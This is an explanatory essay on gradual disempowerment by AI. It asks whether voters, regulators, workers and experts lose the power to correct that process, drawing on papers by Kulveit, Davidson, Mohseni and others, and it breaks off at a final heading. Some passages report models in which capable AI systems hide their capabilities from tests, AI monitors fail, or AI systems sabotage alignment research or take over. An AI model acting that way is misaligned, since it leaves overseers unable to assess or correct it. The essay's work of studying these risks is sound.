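# Whether the capacity to correct declines as AI disempowerment proceeds

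## What correction requires and who does the correcting

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesised process in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in the work that keeps all three running. It doesn't require a sudden takeover or a rebellion by AI systems. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI describes a faster process, in which a very capable system escapes human control and people find out too late to respond.

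The slower version of AI disempowerment seems to leave people time to correct it. On this view, if they lose influence over years, they will notice and become alarmed before the loss is complete, while they still have votes, courts, unions and universities. They can then object, pass laws and take back work that machines do badly.

That reassurance depends on whether the people who would reverse the process are still roughly as able to act halfway through it as they were at the start. If their ability falls as fast as the harm grows, the extra time is worth much less than it seems. If their ability holds steady, or rises once the harm is obvious, the reassurance is sound.

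### The hypothesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the term. The same six researchers published the argument again that July, as *Position*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that no single person steers economies, governments or cultures, yet on the whole these systems produce things that people want. They call this rough fit "alignment", applying to institutions a word that in AI research usually describes an AI system that does what its developers or users intend. They trace the fit, which is not automatic, to two mechanisms.

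Explicit alignment consists of deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy, that push a government or a firm towards what people want. Implicit alignment comes from institutions needing people. A state that lives on income tax needs citizens in paid work, so it has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and more or less willing. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will go along with it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that persuading those soldiers may be the hard part of a coup today. Implicit alignment can protect people without anyone intending it to. The paper notes that it is also easy to overlook, because no one has ever seen a society without it.

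Being needed gives people only limited protection. Duvenaud himself brings up North Korea, where ordinary people have almost no say in how the state treats them. His more limited claim is that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even sympathisers disagree somewhat about which kind of need protects people. The paper gives the example of a state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi accepts the paper's conclusion but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so important. He gives more weight to people's ability to strike, rebel or simply not be there to do the work.

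Where AI does a job better or more cheaply than people, competition pushes firms, parties and governments to use it, because those that hold out lose ground to those that don't. *Gradual Disempowerment* claims that both kinds of alignment weaken as a result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, restates the claim that people become less able to align a system with their values as they become less central to how it works.

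This would look different in each system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios as a class, summarises the three cases. In the economy, machines replace human labour and people also drop out of economic decisions. In culture, large amounts of AI-generated material change how ideas and tastes evolve, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, the end state is an AI-run bureaucracy that works efficiently and has no channel for democratic participation. The three systems also affect one another. For example, a company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

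The early steps of disempowerment need not feel like a loss to anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* sketches a scenario in which AI systems follow their instructions throughout. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers. The people involved see this as success, and their competitors copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, because the systems had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the software behind key services well enough to change it. Signs that the systems are drifting away from what is good for people appear only after that.

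80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain about how likely any of this is. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for the organisation in August 2025, reports that Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent by 2100. This estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. In the same interview, Duvenaud said he thinks the most likely future goes partway along the gradual path and then ends in a faster loss of control, such as a coup.

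### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the human share of influence over a system shrinks, though people's own circumstances may stay the same or improve. In absolute disempowerment, people become worse off in their own terms, and in the extreme case can no longer secure what they need to live.

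Duvenaud's historical comparison is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Its members owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the new entrepreneurs personally, but they mostly had no part in the vast new source of wealth that grew up around them. As far as he understands the history, they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, in a country that had become far richer.

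He expects the two forms to arrive at different times. In the short run, most goods and services become cheaper and better, and "a long period where things are kind of OK" may follow, with people living comfortably alongside a machine economy that keeps doubling. Hardship comes later, once some basic resource such as land or energy runs short and people have to compete with machines for it. He adds that people might lose the contest for political power before the one for resources. The order matters for correction because hunger and homelessness are easy to notice, but someone whose rent is falling may not notice, or much mind, that officials no longer need his cooperation.

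### The correcting agents

Correcting agents are the people and bodies that could reverse the process. Four groups matter most, and they correct in quite different ways.

Voters elect and remove governments. This power reaches further than any other on the list, because a government that fears defeat can change taxes, labour law, military procurement and the powers of every regulator below it. But each vote combines hundreds of questions into one choice, elections happen only every few years, and some large decisions are never put to voters. Duvenaud's example is that no state that built nuclear weapons held a referendum on whether to do so.

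Regulators can demand documents, test a product, fine its maker or take it off the market. They can act between elections and on one case at a time, but a legislature must first give them these powers. They also get much of their information from the firms they oversee.

Workers correct by withholding labour, usually through unions. A strike can hurt an employer within days without the support of a public majority or the consent of a minister, but only if the employer has no good substitute for the strikers. Soldiers who refuse an order and civil servants who will not carry out a policy put pressure on the state in the same way.

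Experts are people whose job is to find out what is going wrong and explain it to those who could not have found out alone. They include scientists, doctors, auditors, engineers and investigative journalists. They can rarely compel anyone to act, but the others involved in correction rely on their knowledge. A regulator cannot enforce a rule against a hazard it has no way to test for, and voters will not punish a government for ignoring a problem they have not heard of.

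Consumers are a borderline case for this list. Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice as a form of explicit control, but most purchases express a taste for a product and aren't intended to correct anything. Organised boycotts are the exception, and they work much like strikes.

### Competence, leverage and coordination

The capacity to correct is what these agents need to reverse a harm, and it has three parts. Competence is the ability to notice a problem, understand it and work out a remedy. Leverage is the ability to penalize those who would have to change course, or to withhold something they need. Coordination is the ability of many people or bodies to act together on a shared aim.

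An agent can have competence, leverage or coordination and still fail to correct a problem because it lacks another of the three. Suppose a union has documented exactly how a scheduling program harms its members, but the company could replace those members within a week. The union has the competence to identify the problem but no leverage to make the company fix it. A regulator may have full legal power to ban a product but employ nobody who can understand the technical file, so it either doesn't use that power or bans the wrong product. Coordination is missing when thousands of people would each give something up to stop a practice if the others did too, but each waits for somebody else to begin.

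Organised crime shows how all three parts can fail together. A growing criminal group in a city bribes a few detectives, so files go missing and the police no longer know who runs what. It threatens witnesses, so prosecutors who know what happened cannot prove it, and arrests no longer do the group much harm. The local newspaper drops a story after someone burns its editor's car, and shopkeepers who pay protection money lose the one place where they might have learned that the whole street was ready to refuse. The city has as many police officers and judges as before, but its capacity to correct has collapsed, and each step made the next easier for the group.

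Early on, a determined mayor could probably have broken the group with the city's own police. Later, only outside help, such as national investigators, would be enough. The critical threshold is the point at which the city's police are no longer enough, and it may come well before the harm is at its worst. The comparison with AI is limited because a criminal group weakens the police on purpose, whereas gradual disempowerment requires no such intention. Whether AI similarly weakens those who could correct it is an empirical question that the analogy cannot answer.

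The three parts can also change in different directions. Duvenaud says people now have a great deal of influence but coordinate badly. He expects their influence to shrink while the ability to coordinate improves, partly because AI systems could one day enforce agreements between rival powers that nobody can enforce now. He asks "what's going to happen first?" and does not claim to know.

### How gradual is gradual

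Many people who call disempowerment "gradual" have in mind something much shorter than the generations the word suggests. thezvi compares it to "slow takeoff", an AI forecasting term for a rise to superhuman AI that might still take only a handful of years. Disempowerment is likewise gradual compared with an overnight takeover, but still takes few years. He reports that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, summarised the argument with a span of perhaps five to ten years. thezvi himself thinks the point of no return could arrive faster.

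thezvi also quotes an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who separates two dates that people often run together. Davidad put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away, and actual human extinction ten to twenty, because robots are hard to build and physical work will hold out longer than office work. The remark dates from early 2025, so the near end of the shorter range has already passed. These are informal guesses and no model stands behind them. What they have in common is a gap of years between the time when people could last change the outcome and the time when they would feel the worst of it.

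In some accounts, disempowerment happens more slowly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 and spreads the process over "thirty-year horizons". Elections and parliaments continue during that time, but the matters they are supposed to decide become too technical for people to contest. Duvenaud's estimate extends to 2100.

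The spread in these timelines matters because voters, regulators and researchers work at their own pace. Most national parliaments sit for four or five years, so a thirty-year process would give voters six or seven chances to change the government, with time in between for a regulator to train staff and for researchers to repeat one another's studies. Todd's five to ten years would give voters one or two chances, and Davidad's range could fall entirely between two elections.

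*Who's in Charge?* predicts a mixed stage before people compete directly with autonomous AI systems. In this stage, teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. Duvenaud said in August 2025 that disempowerment was already happening in a few small ways. In the same interview, Wiblin said he was getting close to spending half of his office time in exchanges with AI systems. His experience fits the description of the mixed stage, though one interviewer's working day is weak evidence about an economy.

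## The case that the power to correct falls as disempowerment advances

Pessimists about correction argue that if people's power over institutions comes largely from institutions needing people, then AI disempowerment also reduces people's ability to stop it. The strongest form of the argument has five steps and a conclusion.

1. To reverse a harm, correcting agents need leverage, competence and coordination.
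2. They have these partly because employers, governments and other institutions need their work, taxes or cooperation.
3. As AI systems do more of the work, institutions need people less.
4. So as AI spreads, correcting agents lose leverage, competence and coordination.
5. The harm grows over the same period, because it also comes from AI replacing people.

Conclusion: the means of correction shrink as the reason for correction grows.

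The size of the loss depends on how large a share "partly" refers to. If constitutional rights and long habit account for most of a voter's influence, and both would survive full automation, every premise could be true and the loss could still be small.

Workers' leverage clearly depends on being needed, since an employer who can do without a worker has little to fear from a strike. Voting seems different, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But Duvenaud, in his interview with Wiblin, calls liberal democracy an "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, the vote is a poor backup for lost economic leverage, because both come from being needed. That is a large claim about history, though, and a right can outlast the conditions that produced it.

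The link between work and voters' competence is less obvious. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models voters who judge policy with knowledge they picked up in their jobs. In Bonomi's example, a customs specialist at a port can assess a new inspection rule, but judging a plan to expand the port requires understanding how inspections, berths and inland transport affect one another. The people who understand this are mostly those who coordinate the whole port. Politicians in the model work harder on policy when voters can tell good policy from bad. Employers pay workers for knowledge that raises output, but nobody pays them for how that knowledge helps them judge policy as voters.

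In Bonomi's model, voters' competence can fall or rise depending on which work AI takes over. When AI takes over coordination, people move into narrower jobs and understand complex policy less well. When it takes over specialist tasks instead, more people coordinate and the electorate understands policy better. In the model, even a small gain in output can lead firms to automate coordination where automating specialist work would do more for overall welfare. Bonomi's survey evidence is modest. Dutch workers answer questions about family policy more accurately when their occupational knowledge fits the questions, and people with supervisory or strategic duties know more about inflation. He doesn't claim that the jobs cause the knowledge.

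The argument that coordination weakens is mostly about speed. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) claims that AI-run platforms change pay, hiring and monitoring faster than workers can organise a response. Software that manages each worker individually also breaks up a bargaining position that workers used to share. Two drivers who see different rates for the same trip share less of a grievance than two dockers on one wage scale. Slow organising can still catch up eventually, so the speed argument supports a delay better than a permanent loss.

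### Why another institution may not step in

People often reply that some other institution will fix the problem. If automation strips workers of bargaining power, the state can redistribute income. If the state stops listening to citizens, democratic habits and public opinion will restrain it. If culture drifts away from what is good for people, perhaps economic policy or regulation can help. Jan Kulveit has met this sequence so often that he calls it a "shell game". He grants that each answer is reasonable alone, but objects that people who give it assume the rescuing institution has not changed. He finds this habit especially common among specialists in a single field. He is drawing on his own conversations, which are weak evidence of how widespread the habit is.

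Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to expect the rescue to fail. The most basic is that the economy, culture and the state influence one another. A government can regulate the companies that lobby it. A culture that prizes human dignity can hold back both, but whoever controls the media can also change the culture. Anyone who expects the state's power over the economy to protect people therefore has to show that the state will use it for them while AI is making the companies it regulates richer.

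They also argue that when one system makes up for the failure of another, the system that helps comes under more strain. Redistribution is an example. A worker who loses her job to an AI system and receives a state income may be no poorer than before, but she used to supply something her employer needed, and now she depends on a state that may need nothing from her. If her payments fall, she has no labour to withhold. Her income then depends on her influence over the government, whereas before she also had the protection of wages and unions. The form of redistribution probably matters. Shares in the machine economy would give her a claim that is harder to cut than a monthly grant, though she would still rely on the state to enforce it.

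Their remaining reason is that the same incentives act on all three systems at once. If three safeguards each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a thousand if the failures were independent, but the chance could be close to one in ten if a single pressure breaks all three. Here that pressure is the competition to replace people with AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends the point to relations between states. It describes a scenario in which leaders sign agreements to limit automation, but any country that cheats gains a decisive economic advantage, while the economies of those that comply shrink.

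Of the three claims, the argument depends most on the one about shared incentives, because two-way influence alone does not determine which side wins. That claim also has the most room for exceptions. A firm can lose its customers within a year to a rival that automates, but a court has no such rival, and a large state with few enemies can survive inefficiency for a long time.

### Disempowerment spirals and the critical threshold

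Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, describe the general pattern behind this argument. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which an ongoing threat weakens an actor's ability to respond to it, which lets the threat weaken the actor further. Their examples include organised crime, which deprives a city of its police and witnesses; HIV, which destroys the immune system that would fight it; and a poisonous company culture, which drives out the talented employees best able to repair it. They offer the idea as a possible answer to people who ask why nobody would just stop the threat if things got bad enough.

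The damage usually extends beyond the original problem. As *Disempowerment spirals* points out, people with HIV can die of infections that would otherwise be minor. Similarly, a ministry that has lost its analysts to automation would also handle a banking crisis or an epidemic worse, and each new problem would occupy staff who might have helped it recover.

Other spirals also have a critical threshold, like the point at which the city needed outside help. A cult member reaches it when they become too isolated and dependent to leave, and a country at war reaches it when it has lost so much industry that it can't make weapons. The cult member still has a bank card then, and the country still has an army. People pass the threshold when they have less power than they need to recover, and because the amount they need keeps growing, this can happen while they still have a good deal of power. A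 spiral can also have several thresholds. In a pandemic, for example, the point after which nobody can limit the spread comes long before the loss of key institutions.

The threshold is hard to see because a right to strike, a power to recall a product and a majority in parliament look the same on paper whether or not they still work, and nobody finds out until someone uses them. A regulator that has not taken an AI system off the market for ten years may have had no reason to, or may no longer be able to, perhaps because hospitals and tax offices now depend on it. The first clear sign that the threshold has passed may therefore be a failed attempt at correction, when it is too late for an easier one. The scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* ends this way, with the pattern becoming obvious only when shutting down the automated systems would mean immediate economic collapse.

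A failed attempt is still an ambiguous sign. Governments pass bad laws and unions mistime strikes even when their underlying power is intact, and a second try often succeeds. Before treating a failure as evidence that a threshold has been passed, one would want to know that the attempt was competent and sincere, and that a similar attempt had worked before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decreases in control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up authority. It also notes that Kulveit and colleagues list finding these tipping points among the open research problems.

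Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they "don't have a tight argument" that most existential risk takes this form. They reason that humanity now has a fair amount of control over its surroundings and that a catastrophe would probably be something people did not want, so people must have lost control at some point beforehand. This supports a loss of power before the catastrophe, but it doesn't show that each loss caused the next, as a spiral requires.

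### Emergencies that crowd out slow erosion

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo argues that institutions lose the ability to deal with slow harms by responding to visible ones, and may become very good at reacting to crises but unable to prevent them. AI systems that select what people see favour whatever holds attention, so sudden and upsetting events crowd out less noticeable risks. Under pressure to act quickly and publicly, officials move money and staff to the latest emergency. An economist who could forecast a systemic failure, for example, leaves because her office keeps interrupting her work. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so officials hand more decisions to AI, lose practice, and become less able to challenge its decisions.

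Sahoo puts this into an equation for capacity, by which he means an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, from 0 to 1. U is 1 if the institution leaves its capacity unused that year and 0 if it uses it. D rises as capacity falls and when AI amplifies public outrage. When D and U are both 1, the institution loses 17 percent of its capacity a year, which halves it in a little under four years.

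With these values, institutions reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss they take 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones 8 to 12. The usual remedies, such as public registers in which people can contest automated decisions, delay that point from about year 18 to about year 25. Sahoo explains that contesting a decision takes expertise and standing, which the institution is losing. Protected budgets for prevention delay it until about year 38.

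Sahoo treats the result that capacity passes a point of no return under all three sets of rates as a sign of robustness, but his equation makes recovery impossible. The term in brackets is never greater than 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but cannot rise, however hard an institution works to retrain its staff. It stays level only if the institution delegates nothing and uses its capacity every year. A model with a term for rebuilding might end quite differently. Sahoo lists other limits, including uncertain rates and an assumption of smooth change.

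His historical check uses the United States federal budget. By his classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and did not return to its old level when the economy recovered from the financial crisis. He also reports this as a fall from about 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, since the federal government spends trillions, but they would fit prevention's share of prevention and emergency spending combined. The dollar figures are some evidence that emergencies can crowd out prevention in one country. They don't test the theory's claims about AI, because most of the decline can hardly be due to officials delegating decisions to advanced AI.

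### A bargaining model of leverage

Sahoo's equation does little to explain why those in charge would listen to people. Mohseni (2026) models this in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will have one because each will need the other. Mohseni treats people and AI systems as two parties dividing a stock of resources, and asks when people end up at least as well off as they were before AI. When he says that an AI "prefers" something, he is describing what it reliably does and makes no claim about what goes on inside it.

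An AI in the model may be aligned, meaning that it gives weight to how people fare. If it gives them no weight, it leaves them resources only because they have leverage, which has two sources. One is dependence, the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. The other is the cost that people could impose if bargaining broke down, measured as a fraction of what the AI can produce. People can stay above their old standard of living only if

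share of resources people need < dependence + cost people can impose

Suppose AI makes every resource in human hands five times as productive. Under the formula Mohseni uses, people then need a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. An AI that would lose 30 percent of its output without them still gains by leaving them that fifth, as long as a fifth is enough to keep them working. If it would lose only 10 percent, people also need the power to destroy more than another 10 percent of its output. That power is likely to shrink as well, because sabotage that destroys a tenth of output today would destroy only a hundredth once output has grown tenfold.

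The condition on dependence does not include the AI's overall capability. People have leverage over even a far more capable AI if it still cannot run its own power plants, and they may have none over a less capable one that can. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as what AI systems can do. Even an AI that depends on people can leave them worse off. If it has strong bargaining power, it gives them just enough to keep them supplying what it needs, and this can be less than they had before.

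Leverage also depends on who supplies what AI needs. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another until each receives only what it would get without an agreement, so leverage belongs to whoever controls something AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's worked cases, a small elite controls computing and its supply chain. The elite stays above its old standard of living until AI is nearly independent, even if the AI gives people no weight. If everyone else also bargains from a weaker position and has more to lose from a conflict, they need a well-aligned AI much earlier to stay above theirs. Average living standards could rise in such a world while most people became worse off. Mohseni compares the rest of the population to citizens of states that depend little on taxes, such as oil states, and tend to be less accountable to their people.

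The model also has a tipping point. Aligned AI systems leave people a share of resources, misaligned ones keep everything, and systems that keep more spread faster. Monitors catch some of the misaligned systems and take away part of their resources. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, each one that turns out to be misaligned weakens the monitoring. Say the aligned systems leave people 20 percent, the monitors at first catch 80 percent of misaligned systems, and each system caught loses half its resources. Misaligned systems then die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more.

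Mohseni models people who can halt the development of more capable AI before any of this happens, and examines what they would know when they had to decide. If people would halt an AI on discovering that it was highly capable, and if AIs lose little by hiding and highly capable ones are not too common, every highly capable AI in the model hides its capability, including the aligned ones. People then learn nothing from tests when they most need them. He also finds that when people value the ability to correct AI for its own sake, making correction more effective means that an AI must be more aligned before it will accept correction at all.

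These results are proofs about a model. The premise that matters most for correction, that people lose leverage as AI grows more capable, is an assumption, as Mohseni says. New tasks for people might keep appearing, and AI would then still depend on people. An AI that could achieve all its goals without affecting what people own would leave them no worse off, even after they lost their leverage.

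### What the argument takes for granted

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes handing over authority from losing any realistic way to take it back. People who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each step from delegation to permanent loss needs its own evidence, and the five-step argument leaves several of these steps unproved.

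One assumption is that the fall is steep. The premises imply that people will have less leverage, but not that they will have too little, and a union with two thirds of its former power may still win. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and he calls the case for expecting AI to become that powerful speculative. It is less speculative for anyone who expects AI to do nearly all human work within a few years, so part of this dispute is about AI forecasts and has little to do with institutions.

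The case also assumes that all agents able to make corrections lose that power together. The claim about shared incentives supports this, but the formal models partly contradict it. In Mohseni's elite case, some people keep their leverage almost to the end, and in Bonomi's model, automation can make voters better judges of policy. A group that keeps its power could act for those who have lost theirs. For instance, engineers at a chip plant might strike over how a government treats people it no longer needs. Whether they would depends on solidarity, which neither model addresses.

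The argument also assumes that no new source of power grows fast enough to replace the old ones. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the process worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he would expect conflict and organised resistance to change its course. People have often fought over new technologies, which gives his objection some support, but he doesn't show that they would win this time. Even Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, who think spirals are the likely route to catastrophe, write that new tools could "radically increase" humanity's capacity to respond. If that happened quickly enough, people could lose every form of power that came from being needed and still be able to correct the process.

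## The case that concern and resources grow as harms become visible

Optimists about correction expect people to try harder to fix a harm as it gets worse. They think this effort matters as much as the loss of power that pessimists emphasize, because an alarmed public with half its old influence might achieve more than a complacent one with all of it. A slow process also leaves time to study the problem, and AI-driven growth may help pay for the remedy.

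### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert described the general idea in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), long before the debate about gradual disempowerment. He writes that "too often we postulate that people will sleepwalk into a disaster", and calls this error sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. He thinks that in most such cases a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked so hard to prevent it.

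He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Forecasters also confuse predictions, which describe what they would bet on, with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A warning may not change much behaviour, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster alarms people more, and the work they then do can make it false. One can read the argument about lost leverage as a warning about what will happen if nobody changes course. The chance of that future actually happening would then be lower.

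Schubert presents sleepwalk bias as a reason for optimism that other reasons can outweigh. He allows that people who study existential risk may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. He also warns against doing less about the risks, because optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating.

A commenter answered Schubert with disasters that people had time to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, yet the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters, only that they do so as often as expected. Another commenter quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams's bolder rule that people always avert a disaster if it approaches slowly enough for them to see it. Adams cites the absence of nuclear war, but someone pointed out that the Soviet Union's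 peaceful collapse surprised nearly everyone, so it hardly shows that people saw a disaster coming and avoided it.

To settle the matter, someone would have to collect a representative sample of past warnings and check how each turned out. Nobody in the discussion had done so, and one participant noted how hard it would be. Both sides chose their own examples, so sleepwalk bias remains plausible, but its size is unknown.

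### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) applies the idea to AI and objects to stories that assume an "inattentive humanity". In one, by Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

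Barnett thought events had already supported Schubert. By late 2023 President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, the UK had held a safety summit, and many leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, all while AI was still fairly harmless. In a comment, Barnett stressed that his claim was about the direction of policy and that he did not think the existing rules were enough. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful AI models.

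Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This shows how easily a new government can undo gains made through public attention, though it does not refute a forecast that runs to 2035. Barnett worried more about bad laws than about inaction. His example is a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the copying itself was legal.

He also made an exception for the long-term drift of AI systems' values, which he said society might not solve by default. Of the problems he discusses, that one looks most like gradual disempowerment, so his optimism is weakest on the question of slow correction.

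*Warning shots* (2026), a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that governments may act on AI without waiting for a catastrophe. Its author, who has followed the subject for more than fifteen years, reports that concern has grown "very fast since the start of 2026". One reason the post gives is self-interest, since a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, whereas most disasters that forced governments to act did not threaten the politicians themselves. One commenter doubts that this reasoning will persuade many people, since beliefs on such matters tend to be emotional and abstract predictions rarely change them.

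The argument that politicians will act to protect their own survival applies poorly to a slow process, because a president or party leader may stay rich, safe and in office during the years when correction would be easiest. The post's other argument is that job losses could create the political will to act. This fits gradual disempowerment better because voters would feel those losses early.

### Davidson's reply to the paper

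Davidson (2025) responds to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He calls his notes "very rough", the product of a couple of days' work. He objects to their economic argument because people who lose their wages need not lose all their income. People own the companies and machines, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. He adds that competition does not force those owners to give anything up, because an owner can tell AI systems to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and keep the proceeds.

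If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects those wages to fall to roughly the cost of running them, because anyone can quickly build more computing power and run more copies. The systems would then have nothing left to save, and governments could tax them if they did. Human owners would also do most of the buying, so they would influence what AI systems produce, including culture. People harmed by addictive AI content would visibly do badly, and others would imitate those who were thriving. Davidson says this argument is not conclusive.

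On politics, he asks how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of a few AI companies would lose power if their AI systems did what these leaders wanted. They have a strong incentive to keep power, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose it. They are few and deal with one another repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep agreements now to benefit from cooperation later.

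Davidson also rejects the assumption that people lose out whenever they hand decisions to AI. He finds human decision-makers selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares insisting on human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If an AI system served people's interests, handing decisions to it could increase their control over what happens to them.

He argues that an AI takeover or a coup might become apparent only when it was too late, with somebody powerful pushing it through, whereas a gradual process "will allow us to understand it much better as it starts to play out". He expects people to respond far more effectively then than they could now, with powerful AI to help them, and he suggests leaving most of the work until that time. He adds that if the process came to make everybody worse off, they would all have a very large incentive to stop it.

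Davidson also expects recovery because he doubts that AI systems would stay somewhat misaligned for long. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in that middle state, where AI systems are misaligned enough to serve people badly but not enough to seize power. Disempowerment takes years, during which millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they are fairly well aligned, they make progress, and the better-aligned systems that result make more. If they secretly sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson allows that AI systems might neither sabotage the research nor care whether it succeeds, in which case the middle state might persist.

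### Whose capacity survives

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or leave power concentrated in a few people. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment is ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment. He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that a state has less reason to serve its citizens once it no longer needs their labour. But he thinks the owners, executives and officials who control AI would keep their power, because Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how these people would lose control too.

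On this reading, a small group keeps the capacity to correct, and most voters, workers and experts would fall outside it. If the harm is that most people have lost their influence, the people best able to reverse it are the ones who gained from it. They might still do so out of conscience or fear of unrest, but Davidson relies on their wish to keep their own power, which gives them no reason to share it. His objection is therefore strong against the claim that humanity as a whole becomes powerless, but it gives much less reason to expect that ordinary voters and unions would do the correcting.

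Davidson also tries to build the best case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers treat warnings as attacks on their status and prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks. The elite consists of hundreds of officials and executives who do not expect to die and who believe that nothing of value is at stake. Rival countries cannot verify each other's AI systems, because none will let another's AI inspect its code and training data. He finds the story more convincing than he expected, but still doubts that change on that scale would happen, partly because power would probably be in fewer hands, which would make coordination easier. That concentration would also leave everyone else less able to correct anything.

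### What the paper's authors answered

In the comments on Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit first disputes what "misaligned" means. He thinks people could be disempowered even by AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Davidson replies that, with AI like that, gradual disempowerment would worry him much less than AI that seeks power. They therefore disagree partly about how well aligned AI has to be before its owners can rely on it.

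Kulveit also denies that owning wealth or holding office guarantees real power. Income from capital is secure only while the state enforces property rights, so more depends on the state. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is spent. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside a government to serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge approve whatever it produces. If the systems served a president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee their loss of power and change the systems' goals. Neither offers evidence on whether officials notice such a loss in time.

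David Duvenaud, replying for Kulveit, explains why property rights would matter more than they do today. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. He adds that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, even with AI advisers. Another participant objects that such limits on investing restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson agrees and concludes that the rules would favour the humans who are allowed to invest, which brings the argument back towards concentrated power.

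David Krueger, another co-author, accepts that leaders may see the danger but argues that they could still fail to stop it. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain that brings a century of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover. If rivals accept such bargains, a more patient leader has to do the same to keep competing. Even when everyone would gain from cooperating, they may fail to agree because there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Krueger also expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition could stop people from using a solution to alignment even if they had one.

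Davidson also asks why the economy, culture and the state, which start out serving people fairly well, would not keep one another that way if they reinforce one another. Krueger grants that their influence on one another could help or harm people. The outcome then depends on how the pressure to hand over power compares with the reasons to keep it.

One reply in the thread points out that political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers. Leaders who ignore good human advisers could also ignore truthful AI ones, perhaps because they prefer flattery.

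### How kings lost their power

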